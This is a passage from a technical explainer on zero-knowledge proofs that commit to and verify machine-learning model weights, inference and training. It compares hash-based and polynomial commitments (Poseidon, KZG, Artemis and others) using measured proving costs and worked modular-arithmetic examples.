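| 1 point | 14,979 | $2,494.90 | $1,590.50 |

These prices are for the smallest of three MobileNets. The larger ones are more accurate but take much longer to prove. "Top-5 accuracy" below is how often the right category is among the model's five best guesses.

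| Input image size | Top-5 accuracy | Proving time, 2022 | Proving time, later version | Verification, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 59.1% | 163 s | 92 s | 0.23 s |
| 224 × 224 | 75.7% | 1,531 s | 832 s | 2.32 s |
| 192 × 192 | 79.2% | 2,458 s | 851 s | 3.23 s |

The prices in the first table include hashing the weights, but the times in the second do not. Kang and colleagues say only that committing to the weights takes approximately as much work as the inference. They presumably mean the work of proving the inference, in which case the hash roughly doubles the prover's work. About half of the $99.93 would then pay for hashing the same weights 600 times. Lycklama and colleagues warn that the hash's share rises as models grow.

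A buyer who later uses the model as a service doesn't need a proof for every answer. If a provider has tampered with more than 1% of its predictions, 366 random checks will miss this only about 2.5% of the time, however many predictions there are. Kang and colleagues put the cost of those checks at $60.96, which adds 4% to the $1,500 that Google charged to classify a million images. The comparison optimistically assumes that a proof for Google's model would cost as little as one for the smallest MobileNet.

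### Benchmark scores as portable certificates

South and colleagues turned the accuracy check into a document that a developer can publish once and anyone can verify. Their *evaluation attestation* contains, for each test item, the input, the model's output, a proof and the weight hash. All the proofs share one verification key. A reader checks the proofs, confirms that the hash is the same in every item, and compares the outputs with the right answers. To measure fairness, the reader can do the same for each group of people in the test data.

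Publishing every output also allows audits that the developer never planned. For example, the outputs may show that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy works much better on white and male faces. Publishing only a proof of the overall score makes the model harder to copy, but rules out this kind of check.

The system uses ezkl, an open-source toolkit that reads models in the common ONNX format and translates each operation into constraints for Halo2. South and colleagues tried it on several kinds of model. The measurements below are for a single inference.

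| Model | Weights | Constraints | Proving time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

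The image generator has four times as many weights as nanoGPT but takes a twentieth of the time to prove, because the number of constraints depends on how many operations the model performs. Memory was the main obstacle because the prover has to hold the whole proving key, so South and colleagues used a machine with a terabyte of RAM.

A benchmark multiplies these times by the number of test items. The standard test set of handwritten digits has 10,000 images, so a full attestation for the small convolutional network would take nearly nine hours. Language models take longer, since each *token*, or fragment of text, needs its own proof. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. At 46 minutes per token, an answer of 100 tokens would take more than three days on one machine, although the prover can generate the whole answer first and then prove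 the tokens in parallel. This nanoGPT was about 500 times smaller than the smallest GPT-2, the 2019 model whose design it copies. Proofs have since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system, zkGPT, that proves an inference of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds.

### When a "hash" is not a hash

South and colleagues call their published value a hash throughout the main text, but an appendix describes the circuit as using "ZKG hashing", apparently a slip for KZG, a widely used polynomial commitment. The appendix cites a post by ezkl's developers, *Removing additional commitment cost*. So these attestations probably did not recompute a Poseidon hash. A hash and a KZG commitment would serve the same purpose for the reader of an attestation.

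The toolkit itself offers both methods. EZKL's *Visibility*, a page of its documentation, uses a model with one weight, c, which computes z = c·x + y. The developer can treat c in four ways:

- **Private.** The prover can choose c freely. If x = 2, y = 1 and z = 7, the proof shows that the prover knows a suitable c, here 3. In the next proof, c could be 5.
- **Fixed.** The setup builds c into the circuit, so the verification key serves as an implicit commitment. Any change to the weights requires a new verifier.
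- **Hashed.** The proof file contains a hash of c. Proving is slower, but after an update the verifier only has to expect a different hash.
- **KZG commitment.** The proof file contains a KZG commitment to c.

The weights are private by default. If a developer keeps this setting, the proofs are valid but don't commit the developer to any particular model, so an auditor should check the setting first.

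South and colleagues give no separate figure for the commitment's overhead. They mention only that proofs can be faster if the developer turns off both weight privacy and hashing, which makes sense when the weights are already public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls ezkl the most mature open-source library of its kind, but also an early beta that is not yet suitable for production.

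### From the training data to the audit

A commitment to finished weights says nothing about how the developer obtained them. A copyright holder, for example, wants to know what the model learned from. In July 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and the four authors of the 2022 MobileNet paper presented a protocol called ZkAudit at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their paper, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extends the chain of proofs back to the training data:

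1. **Commit to the data.** The developer publishes a commitment to every training example, in sorted order.
2. **Fix the order of training.** A public source of randomness decides the order in which training uses the examples. A developer who could choose the order might be able to plant hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.
3. **Prove the training.** The model learns by *gradient descent*: it processes a batch of examples, the training program works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and it adjusts the weights slightly. The developer proves each of these steps, starting from random weights or from a public model.
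4. **Commit to the weights.** The developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. **Answer questions.** An auditor sends a function F of the data and the weights. The developer publishes the result with a proof that it computed F correctly.

The proof in step 5 has to hash the weights again and match the commitment from step 4. Otherwise the developer could train one model honestly and answer questions about another. The data commitments work the same way and prevent the developer from presenting a harmless dataset to an auditor who asks about copyright.

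For D training examples and T training steps, there are at most D + 4T hashes and proofs, and an attacker needs to forge only one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that millions of steps therefore reduce the security level by about 25 bits. That leaves a little over 100 of the usual 128 bits, which is still enough to make an attack infeasible.

### Keeping the accuracy

Training needs finer arithmetic than inference because each step changes a weight only slightly, and coarse rounding can erase the change. For instance, if the program stores numbers in thousandths, adding 0.0003 to a weight does nothing. ZkAudit multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds the result to an integer. A larger factor preserves more detail but needs larger lookup tables. Proving a training step on one image with a full-size MobileNet took 47.5 seconds with a factor of 2^12 and 328.3 seconds with 2^15.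 Verification took 10 milliseconds in both cases.

The earlier MobileNet circuits always rounded down when dividing. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer instead. To prove that b is a/c rounded in this way, the prover supplies b and a remainder r and shows that

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7/4, this gives 18 = 8 · 2 + 2, so the answer is 2, whereas rounding down gives 1. With this change, the three MobileNets from 2022 reached top-5 accuracies of 70.4%, 86.3% and 88.8%, each about ten points higher than before. Much of the apparent accuracy loss in the first proofs therefore came from rounding down in division.

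Waiwitlikhit and colleagues then tested whole training runs. They fine-tuned MobileNets on three image datasets and trained a small recommender on about 900,000 film ratings. From the dimensions they give, the recommender has about a million weights. Its error matched that of ordinary floating-point training, and the image classifiers lost less than one point of accuracy.

| Task | Training images | Ordinary training | ZkAudit |
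|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases, 23 classes | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Cars, 196 classes | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The cheapest proof of training that stayed within one point of ordinary accuracy would cost an estimated $282. The other costs for full training runs are also estimates. The team ran the training, then calculated what the proofs would cost on rented cloud machines at $1.286 an hour.

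### What the audits cost

In a *censorship audit*, a user suspects that a recommender is suppressing an item, and the developer proves how the item ranks against a random sample of others. In a *copyright audit*, the proof shows that no training image is too similar to the copyright holder's work, based on features that a neural network extracts. An audit of *demographic disparity* assigns each item to a demographic group and proves summary statistics. A *counterfactual audit* tests how the recommendations would change if the inputs or training settings were different, so the developer has to train the model twice.

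| Audit | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, rank within 5 points (600 samples) | Recommender | $0.42 |
| Censorship, rank within 1 point (14,979 samples) | Recommender | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic disparity | Flower classifier | $108 |
| Counterfactual | Recommender | $8,456 |

The censorship audit prices cover only answering the audit question, not proving the training run. Nearly all of the $8,456 pays for proving two training runs, so proving one must cost about $4,200, and someone has to pay that before a $10.59 audit is possible. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of what a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. But it pays for about 6,600 hours of machine time, for a recommender far smaller than the ones such companies use.

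The copyright audit covers only the 1,020 flower photographs used for fine-tuning, at a cost of about ten cents each. When training starts from a public model, as step 3 allows, the committed dataset doesn't include the images used to train that public model, so the audit can't tell photographers whether their work was among them.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that developers can keep "their models and data secret", but the full text limits this to the data and the weights, and lists the public architecture as one of the protocol's two main limitations. The other is *data poisoning*, in which somebody manipulates the training examples. ZkAudit would still correctly prove that the developer trained on the manipulated data.

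ZkAudit needs a hash in every audit, and the paper names Poseidon as a suitable one, but it doesn't price the hashing separately. More recent work on larger models reports the commitment time separately. Liang and colleagues report 138 to 206 seconds to commit to models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 41 to 59 seconds for the proof. For VeriLoRA, which proves the fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports 156 to 554 seconds for the commitment and 122 to 249 seconds for each training step.

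## Why does hashing inside the proof become so costly at the size of a model?

The language model GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the slimmed-down version that Lycklama and colleagues use as a benchmark has 81.3 million weights. If the developer gives each weight its own field element and hashes two elements per Poseidon call, hashing the model takes about 40.7 million calls. At 243 constraints per call, that is 9.9 billion constraints. A path through a 32-level Merkle tree takes 7,776 constraints, so hashing this one small model is as much work as proving 1.27 million such paths.

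Outside a proof, the same hash would take only about 22 minutes at the 0.033 milliseconds per permutation that Grassi and colleagues measured. Inside a proof, the prover also has to store a value for every constraint. At 32 bytes per value, it needs 316 gigabytes before it has committed to anything, compared with a quarter of a megabyte for the Merkle path. A wider Poseidon state, with eight elements per call, would still need 4.1 billion constraints.

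Arranging the weights in a Merkle tree doesn't help. Trees are efficient for coins because a proof that spends one coin needs only the path from that coin to the root, not the other four billion leaves. GPT-2 uses nearly all its weights for every token, so the prover would have to rebuild the whole tree. For n weights, a binary tree takes n − 1 hashes, about twice as many as feeding the weights through a single sponge.

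Tests on small inputs can hide this growth, so they are weak evidence of the cost for a full model. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, propose to establish who trained a model by committing to a series of its saved checkpoints. They chose Poseidon because it needed 316 constraints per call in their implementation, against 2,753 for a Pedersen hash. Their test vectors had between 4 and 256 weights. On a single thread, the prover took 28.9 seconds for 64 weights, 55.2 for 128 and 109.4 for 256. At that rate, GPT-2 would take about 400 days, though this is a crude extrapolation because a real prover would use many threads and the measured times include work on a Merkle tree.

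### Packing several weights into one element

The count of 9.9 billion assumes a wasteful layout. A field element has about 254 bits and a quantized weight may have only 8, so the developer can pack 31 weights into one element:

P = w₀ + 256·w₁ + 256²·w₂ + … + 256³⁰·w₃₀.

In R1CS this sum is free, and the hash then needs only one thirty-first as many calls. (A field has no negative numbers, and −3 becomes p − 3, which is enormous. The circuit therefore has to add an offset to signed weights before packing them.)

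The packed value identifies the weights only if each one is in its proper range. For example, in the field of numbers modulo 103, the 3-bit weights 5 and 2 pack into 5 + 8 × 2 = 21, but 13 and 1 also give 13 + 8 × 1 = 21. Without a range check, a developer could publish the hash for the weights 5 and 2, then run the network with 13 and 1, and the proof would still verify. The proof would no longer be about the committed model, even though the hash function would still be collision-resistant.

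The circuit therefore needs a *range check* on every weight. In R1CS, this takes one constraint per bit and one more to tie the bits to the weight. The table shows the effect for GPT-2's 81.3 million weights.

| Layout | Poseidon calls | Constraints for hashing | Constraints for range checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per element | 40.7 million | 9.9 billion | none | 9.9 billion |
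| Fifteen 16-bit weights per element | 2.7 million | 0.66 billion | 1.38 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Thirty-one 8-bit weights per element | 1.3 million | 0.32 billion | 0.73 billion | 1.05 billion |

Packing 31 weights together thus reduces the number of constraints by a factor of about nine, and the range checks then need more constraints than the hash. Range checks take less work with lookups, since one lookup in a table of 256 entries can check an 8-bit weight. Kang and colleagues already use lookups for range checks in their circuits. Packing saves much less in a 31-bit field, because only three 8-bit weights fit into an element.

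Packing also matters when comparing Poseidon with SHA-256, which takes bytes and so packs its input anyway. One SHA-256 block holds 64 weights of 8 bits, so it needs 436 constraints per weight. Poseidon with one weight per element needs 121.5. Without packing, SHA-256 therefore needs less than four times as many constraints as Poseidon, compared with 115 times as many for full-sized inputs.

It is hard to tell how much published systems use packing. Kang and colleagues say they apply an existing Poseidon circuit to the weights, and Lycklama and colleagues say they use the Poseidon component of the Halo2 library, but neither group says how many weights go into each element. We therefore can't work out the number of hash calls from their measured times, and 9.9 billion is best read as the count without packing. *Sable* (2026), which proves the inference of large language models, uses "packs"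 in a different sense. It arranges the model's tensors into columns of up to 2^23 values for a polynomial commitment. This reduces the number of columns, which determines the size of the proof, but it doesn't put several weights into one element.

### Six models, with and without a hash

Lycklama and colleagues measured what the hash adds in practice. They used existing Halo2 circuits for six models and first proved one inference of each without a commitment, which is the baseline for every multiple below. They then added a Poseidon or SHA-256 hash of the weights to each circuit. The SHA-256 version extends Zcash's table-based design, so it already benefits from lookups.

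The models range from a minimal digit classifier to GPT-2. ResNet-18, MobileNet and VGG-16 classify photographs, and the diffusion model is a small image generator. "Operations" means the floating-point operations in one ordinary inference. The results are for Halo2 with KZG commitments.

| Model | Weights | Operations per weight | Baseline | With Poseidon | With SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
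| Digit classifier | 8,100 | 55 | 2.9 s | 18.5× | 26.6× |
| ResNet-18 | 281,000 | 292 | 55 s | 3.8× | 20.9× |
| MobileNet | 3.5 million | 172 | 1,071 s | 3.3× | out of memory |
| VGG-16 | 15.2 million | 41 | 459 s | 11.7× | out of memory |
| Diffusion | 19.5 million | 1,174 | 4,433 s | 3.9× | out of memory |
| GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 2.3 | 3,964 s | out of memory | out of memory |

SHA-256 worked only for the two smallest models. With Poseidon, proving GPT-2 ran out of memory on a machine with 4 terabytes, the largest that Lycklama and colleagues could rent, while the same proof without a commitment needed 528 gigabytes. Adding the Poseidon commitment also raised memory use from 72 to 547 gigabytes for VGG-16 and from 515 to 1,433 gigabytes for the diffusion model.

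They repeated the test with the *inner product argument* (IPA), a polynomial commitment that needs no trusted setup. The multiples hardly changed, at 3.2 to 19.1 for Poseidon, and GPT-2 failed again. But the choice of commitment affects how long an auditor takes to verify a proof. With KZG, verification takes about 10 milliseconds for most models, with or without the Poseidon hash. With IPA, verification time grows with the size of the circuit, and the hash raised it from 0.7 to 6.4 seconds for VGG-16.

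The digit classifier has the highest multiple for Poseidon, but much of this seems to be fixed overhead. Poseidon added about 51 seconds to the classifier's proof and 154 seconds to the proof for ResNet-18, which has 35 times as many weights and ran on the same type of machine. The diffusion result also reflects a change of elliptic curve. With either hash, the two largest models needed more rows than BN254 allows, so Lycklama and colleagues moved those runs to BLS12-381, where each operation is slower.

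Table sizes also go up in jumps because, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* notes, the number of rows must be a power of two. If a network fills 700,000 of 1,048,576 rows, a hash that fits into the remaining third adds little work for the prover. If the hash needs even one more row than that, the developer has to double the table or rearrange it into more columns.

### Why the multiple is higher for VGG-16 than for MobileNet

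The diffusion model has more weights than VGG-16 but a far lower multiple, so size alone can't explain the results. Lycklama and colleagues attribute the differences to the ratio of weights to computation.

MobileNet and VGG-16 make the clearest comparison because one inference takes about 600 million operations in both. VGG-16 has more than four times as many weights, and Poseidon added about 4,900 seconds to its proving time, compared with 2,450 for MobileNet. Without the hash, proving VGG-16 took less than half as long as proving MobileNet, partly because it ran on a machine with twice as many processors. Hashing therefore multiplied the proving time by 11.7 for VGG-16 and by 3.3 for MobileNet.

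The number of operations per weight depends on how often a network reuses its weights. An image classifier slides small filters across a picture and uses the same weights at every position. MobileNet does this on full-sized photographs, while this VGG-16 works on thumbnails, which have fewer positions. A language model hardly reuses its weights within a token. For each token, GPT-2 performs two operations with a typical weight, multiplying it by one number and adding the result to a sum, while hashing that weight without packing takes about 120 constraints.

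Operations per weight are only a rough guide. The diffusion model does seven times as many operations per weight as MobileNet, yet its multiple is slightly higher, even allowing for the change of curve. Proving time also depends on work that an operation count doesn't include, such as lookups for the non-linear steps. GPT-2 took nearly nine times as long to prove as VGG-16, although it has less than a third of the operations.

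The baseline proving time per weight predicts the multiple better. Leaving out the digit classifier, it was 30 seconds per million weights for VGG-16 and between 197 and 306 for the other three models that finished with Poseidon. VGG-16 had by far the highest multiple of the four, and MobileNet, with the longest baseline per weight, had the lowest. The other two fell in between, with nearly equal multiples. The time Poseidon added varied much less, from roughly 320 to 700 seconds per million weights. At those rates, hashing GPT-2 would have taken between 7 and 16 hours with enough memory, and the whole proof would have taken about 8 to 15 times as long as the baseline. These estimates extrapolate across different machines, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

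The multiple therefore also grows as proof systems for neural networks get faster. In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson rescale a network's neurons so that the inputs to its activation functions fall into a narrower range, which allows smaller lookup tables. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, this cut proving time from 564 to 430 seconds. The network still has the same number of weights, so hashing them would take as long as before and make up a larger share of the proving time. zkGPT proves an inference of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds, and several hours of hashing would take a thousand or more times as long.

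### Web pages and sensor readings

Poseidon does much better on the kind of input it was designed for. Lycklama and colleagues also tested TLSNotary, a system that lets people prove what a website has sent them. A notary signs a commitment to the page without seeing its contents, and the user later proves a statement about the page, in this case that they are old enough to use a service. The pages ranged from a 520-byte bank balance to a 64-kibibyte (KiB) set of identity credentials.

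The test used ProveKit, which is transparent (it needs no trusted setup), and Barretenberg, which is based on KZG. Each multiple is the prover's time divided by its time for the same proof without a commitment.

| Page | Size | Poseidon, ProveKit | Poseidon, Barretenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | 520 bytes | 1.11× | 7.4× |
| Spotify top artist | 2.3 KiB | 1.31× | 8.6× |
| X account settings | 3.9 KiB | 1.70× | 9.2× |
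| Discord message | 9.8 KiB | 2.10× | 10.9× |
| Uber profile | 16 KiB | 2.41× | 13.1× |
| ID.me credentials | 64 KiB | 3.43× | 17.1× |

With ProveKit, Poseidon added only 11% overhead for the bank page. It also outperformed Artemis, Lycklama and colleagues' proposed alternative, on the two smallest pages, because Artemis has a fixed overhead that outweighs its savings on short inputs. Poseidon no longer had this advantage by 3.9 KiB.

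Multiples are misleading here because the age check is so simple that its baseline proof takes between 0.02 and 0.5 seconds. The multiples in the Barretenberg column are comparable to the worst in the table of models. Yet even at 17.1 times the baseline, Poseidon adds less than eight seconds, and few users would abandon a proof over that. For the diffusion model, a multiple of 3.9 adds three and a half hours. At one byte per weight, GPT-2 is about 1,200 times as large as the largest of these pages.

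Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data, is another case with a short input. In the system that Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024) describe in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning*, certified sensors sign a Poseidon hash of each batch of readings. To prove that it trained on exactly those readings, a participant recomputes the hash inside the proof and checks the signature. For a batch of 10 readings, these checks raised the number of constraints from 2.24 million to 2.40 million, or 7%. For 40 readings, the increase was only 2%, because each further reading added about 1,000 constraints to the checks and 228,000 to the training step. The hash adds little here because the circuit does so much computation with each number it hashes, whereas a language model does very little with each weight.

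### Hashing the same weights again

A model's weights stay the same throughout an audit, but the prover still has to hash them again in every proof. Merkle proofs and sensor checks have little such repetition to avoid because their inputs are usually new.

If the 600-image accuracy test from Kang and colleagues were applied to VGG-16, proving the 600 inferences would take about three days, based on the times Lycklama and colleagues measured on their machine. Hashing the same 15.2 million weights 600 times would take another 34 days.

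The developer could put many images into one proof and hash the weights once. For VGG-16, a proof covering about 100 images would reduce the added time to roughly a tenth of the baseline. But a larger circuit also needs more memory. If memory grew in proportion to the number of images, 100 inferences at 72 gigabytes each would need over 7 terabytes, and the machine on which GPT-2 failed had 4 terabytes.

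Memory is a problem even without a hash. According to Maheri and colleagues, a Halo2 proof for Tiny-ViT, an image classifier with about 5 million weights, needs more than 10 terabytes of memory. They therefore split the network into 24 parts and proved each one separately, with commitments to the values passed from one part to the next. Each part needed 650 gigabytes on average and took about 18 minutes, or about seven hours for all 24 in sequence. A developer could split the hashing in the same way, which would reduce the peak memory but not the total work, and each extra boundary would need its own check.

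### Which numbers go into the hash

The nodes of a Poseidon Merkle tree are already field elements, but a developer has to choose how to quantize a model before publishing its hash. A weight of 0.3 becomes 1,229 with a scale factor of 2^12 and 9,830 with a scale factor of 2^15, so the two versions of the model have different hashes. A developer who later wants more precision has to publish a new hash and persuade auditors that it belongs to the same model.

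The loss of accuracy from this conversion can be small. Maheri and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.9% for ResNet-20 and from 72.2% to 71.4% for Tiny-ViT with a factor of 2^12.

The choice of field causes a similar difficulty. Lycklama and colleagues could switch to another curve when their tables got too large, because they were running a benchmark. A developer who had published a Poseidon hash on BN254 a year earlier could not simply switch, because the same weights have a different hash on BLS12-381. A SHA-256 hash does not depend on the field, but the attempt to use SHA-256 on 3.5 million weights ran out of memory.

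Low precision can also weaken secrecy when a system commits to the weights one row at a time. Liang and colleagues point out that a row of quantized weights has a small effective range, so an auditor could guess the row and check the guess against its commitment. To prevent this, they mix a random value into each row's commitment. A developer who splits a large hash into pieces to save memory would need to do the same for every piece.

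## How can a proof be tied to a commitment without recomputing the hash?

The developer can publish a polynomial commitment instead of a hash. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial,

w(X) = w₀ + w₁X + w₂X² + …,

and commits to that polynomial once. In each later proof, the circuit takes the weights that the network actually uses and computes the value of their polynomial at a random point β. The developer then opens the published commitment at β. If the two values match, the weights are almost certainly the same. A SNARK that ties its private inputs to an earlier commitment in this way, or by a related method, is a *commit-and-prove SNARK*.

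### Why one random point is enough

Suppose the developer has committed to the weights 5 and 2, modulo 103, but runs the network with 13 and 1. The polynomials are 5 + 2X and 13 + X. At β = 10 they give 25 and 23, so the check fails. They agree only where 5 + 2X = 13 + X, which means X = 8, and a random point therefore exposes the swap 102 times out of 103. (The packing formula in the previous section gave these two pairs the same value because it amounts to evaluating the polynomials at 8, a point that everyone knows in advance.)

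The general rule is the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is zero at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Applying the lemma to the difference between two polynomials limits the chance that different weights pass. For GPT-2, d is about 81.3 million, or 2^26, so this bound is about 2^−228 in a 254-bit field. In a 31-bit field it would be nearly 4%, which is far too high, so a system that uses a small field has to draw β from a larger extension of it.

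This assumes that the developer has fixed the network's weights before it learns β. A developer that knew β would be 10 could run the network with weights 15 and 1, because 15 + 10 is also 25. If the network had millions of weights, the developer could choose all but one of them freely and set the last one to make the total match.

The prover therefore has to commit to the table columns that hold the weights before it receives β, and then fill in the columns that depend on β. In a non-interactive proof there is nobody to draw β, so the prover computes it by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. This means that changing a single weight changes β. The developer can keep trying other weights, but each attempt has a 2^−228 chance of success, which is too small for retrying to be practical.

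Halo2 lets a circuit use such a random point, but Barretenberg doesn't expose it, so Lycklama and colleagues had to write a small patch for the prover.

### Three kinds of polynomial commitment

**KZG** commitments depend on a secret number τ. *ZKTorch* (2025), a paper on a compiler for machine-learning proofs, describes a setup that produces a public list of elliptic-curve points encoding 1, τ, τ², τ³ and so on without revealing τ. The developer combines these points into a single point that encodes w(τ). A KZG commitment is therefore itself an evaluation at a random point that nobody is supposed to know.

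To prove that w(x) = y, the developer computes the quotient

q(X) = (w(X) − y) / (X − x)

and sends a curve point that encodes q(τ). The division leaves no remainder exactly when the claimed value is right. For 5 + 2X at the point 10, the numerator is 5 + 2X − 25 = 2X − 20, and the quotient is 2. With a false value of 26, the numerator would be 2X − 21, which X − 10 does not divide. The verifier checks the relation with a pairing, and the opening proof is one curve point however many weights there are.

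Anyone who knows τ can break the binding. For example, if τ were 8, the weights 5 and 2 would have the same commitment as 13 and 1. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a prototype for proving randomly chosen parts of a language model's inference, uses parameters that the software generates locally. The paper says these are good enough for measuring costs, but that whoever generated them may know τ. A real deployment would need parameters from a public ceremony.

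**Pedersen** commitments need no secret to generate their public parameters, which are curve points h₁, h₂, … with no known relation between them. The commitment is the sum w₀h₁ + w₁h₂ + … plus a random multiple of one extra point. That multiple makes the commitment *perfectly hiding*, because any set of weights could have produced it. To open it at β, the prover uses an inner product argument. The proof is short, but verification time grows with the number of weights.

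**Hash-based** commitments use error-correcting codes and Merkle trees instead of elliptic curves. The developer encodes the weights, for example by evaluating their polynomial at many more points than it has coefficients, and builds a Merkle tree over the results. Different weights have encodings that differ almost everywhere, so a verifier who checks a few random leaves will very probably notice a change. *Sable* publishes a SHA-256 hash of the top nodes of such trees. It encodes the weights once per model, and each proof only opens the existing commitment. SHA-256 is practical here because the verifier checks the hashes outside the circuit, and only for the leaves it requests.

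| | KZG | Pedersen with inner product argument | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | Yes | No | No |
| Binding against a quantum computer | No | No | Probably |
| Size of an opening proof | One curve point | Small | Large |
| Verifier's work per opening | Constant | Proportional to the number of weights | Grows slowly |
| Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum | Yes | Yes | No |

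In the web-page tests from the previous section, proofs were 15 kilobytes with the KZG-based system and 336 to 446 kilobytes with ProveKit, which uses hash-based commitments.

A developer with a large quantum computer could compute the relations between the curve points and open an old KZG or Pedersen commitment to a different model. Nobody could use the computer to learn the weights from a Pedersen commitment, because perfect hiding doesn't depend on computing power. The loss of binding would not affect audits verified before such a machine exists, but it would affect a commitment meant to hold for decades.

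### LegoSNARK and Lunar: linking two commitments

Many proof systems already commit to the witness internally. The weights then appear in two commitments, the published one and a new internal one that the prover makes for each proof. LegoSNARK (Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, 2019) adds a *linking proof* that both contain the same weights.

The linking proof shows that two commitments with different keys open to the same vector, according to *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), which adapts the technique to secrets shared among several parties. The prover multiplies the vector and the random values from both commitments by a fixed matrix from the setup, which produces a single curve point. LegoSNARK was originally an extension of Groth16, a proof system for R1CS. Lycklama and colleagues extended LegoSNARK to Plonk-style circuits.

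In Plonk-style tables, the weights may share a column with other values, so they can sit at different positions in the published polynomial and in the internal one. Lunar (2021), by an overlapping team, handles this by proving that one polynomial contains a shifted copy of the other. This works only for stretches of weights that are contiguous and in order within a column, and each stretch needs its own proof. Lycklama and colleagues used neural-network circuits that arrange the weights in rows, so they had to transpose the layout before Lunar was practical. They also had to implement Lunar themselves, because it was published without an implementation.

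The Plonk-style versions of LegoSNARK and Lunar use KZG, so they need a trusted setup. One earlier attempt to avoid this setup, zkFFT, works with Pedersen commitments, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of committed values. Lycklama and colleagues measured 152 seconds with zkFFT for the digit classifier with 8,100 weights, which takes less than 4 seconds to prove without a commitment. They didn't test zkFFT on anything larger.

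### Artemis: comparing the values directly

Artemis has the circuit compute the value of the polynomial, as in the example with 5 and 2, and compares that value with an opening of the published commitment, instead of linking the published commitment to an internal one. It works with any proof system that supports random challenges and can reveal a single value from its table, which includes most modern SNARKs. The published commitment must be of a type that can be added to others, such as KZG or Pedersen.

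Revealing w(β) itself would leak information about the weights, so Artemis adds a random mask μ. One proof goes as follows:

1. The prover draws μ and sends a commitment to it.
2. The prover commits to its table, which includes the weights and μ, and then receives two random numbers, α and β.
3. The circuit computes ρ = μ + α · w(β). The prover reveals ρ and proves that this is the value in the table.
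4. The verifier adds the commitment to μ and α times the published commitment. The sum is a commitment to μ + α · w(X), and the prover opens it at β. The verifier accepts only if the result is ρ.

With the weights 5 and 2, μ = 50, α = 3 and β = 10, the circuit computes ρ = 50 + 3 · 25 = 125, which is 22 modulo 103. The combined commitment is to the polynomial 50 + 3 · (5 + 2X) = 65 + 6X, which is also 22 modulo 103 at X = 10. If the network used the weights 13 and 1 instead, the circuit would get 50 + 3 · 23 = 119, which is 16 modulo 103, and the check would fail. Because each proof uses a new random μ, ρ is equally likely to be any of the 103 values, whatever the weights are.

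The factor α prevents a developer from using the mask to hide a change in the weights. The mask should be a constant, but the verifier sees only a commitment to it. Without α, the developer could commit to 58 − X instead of 50. Adding this to the committed 5 + 2X gives 63 + X, which is what the circuit computes from 50 and the false weights 13 and 1, so the check would pass at every β. With α = 3, the published side becomes 73 + 5X and the circuit's side becomes 89 + 3X, and these agree only at X = 8. The developer has to commit to the mask before it learns α, so it can't adjust the mask to fit α.

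### Horner's rule

The circuit still has to evaluate a polynomial with millions of coefficients. An obvious way is to compute all the powers of β, multiply each by its weight and add up the products, but then the table needs as many extra cells for the powers as for the weights. Artemis uses *Horner's rule* instead, which rewrites the polynomial as

w₀ + β(w₁ + β(w₂ + …)).

The circuit starts with the last weight and works backwards, at each step multiplying the running total by β and adding the next weight. For the weights 5, 2 and 4 with β = 10, the totals are 4, then 2 + 10 · 4 = 42, then 5 + 10 · 42 = 425, which is 13 modulo 103. Each step uses the same operation, so a single custom gate can check every step. Lycklama and colleagues report that this method reduces the total proving time for GPT-2 by 22% compared with storing the powers of β.

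If there are more weights than rows, the circuit handles several weights per row. For two columns, it groups the polynomial as (w₀ + βw₁) + β²((w₂ + βw₃) + …), so each row handles one even-numbered and one odd-numbered weight. Artemis can also combine several commitments, such as one to the weights and one to a dataset, by multiplying each by a different power of α, so the verifier needs only one opening.

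In R1CS, each step of Horner's rule takes one constraint because it has one multiplication. Evaluating the polynomial for GPT-2 takes about 81 million constraints, compared with 9.9 billion for Poseidon without packing and 1.05 billion with 31 weights packed into each element. Each weight is a separate coefficient of the polynomial, so the check needs neither packing nor the range checks that make packing safe.

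### What the checks cost

Lycklama and colleagues tested the three constructions on the same six models used to test Poseidon and SHA-256. Each number is again the proving time divided by the time for the same proof without a commitment.

| Model | LegoSNARK (KZG) | Artemis (KZG) | Lunar (KZG) | Artemis (no trusted setup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 1.05× | 1.07× | 1.30× | 1.07× |
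| ResNet-18 | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.24× | 1.03× |
| MobileNet | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.20× | 1.03× |
| VGG-16 | 1.04× | 1.05× | 1.15× | 1.14× |
| Diffusion | 1.02× | 1.02× | 1.14× | 1.05× |
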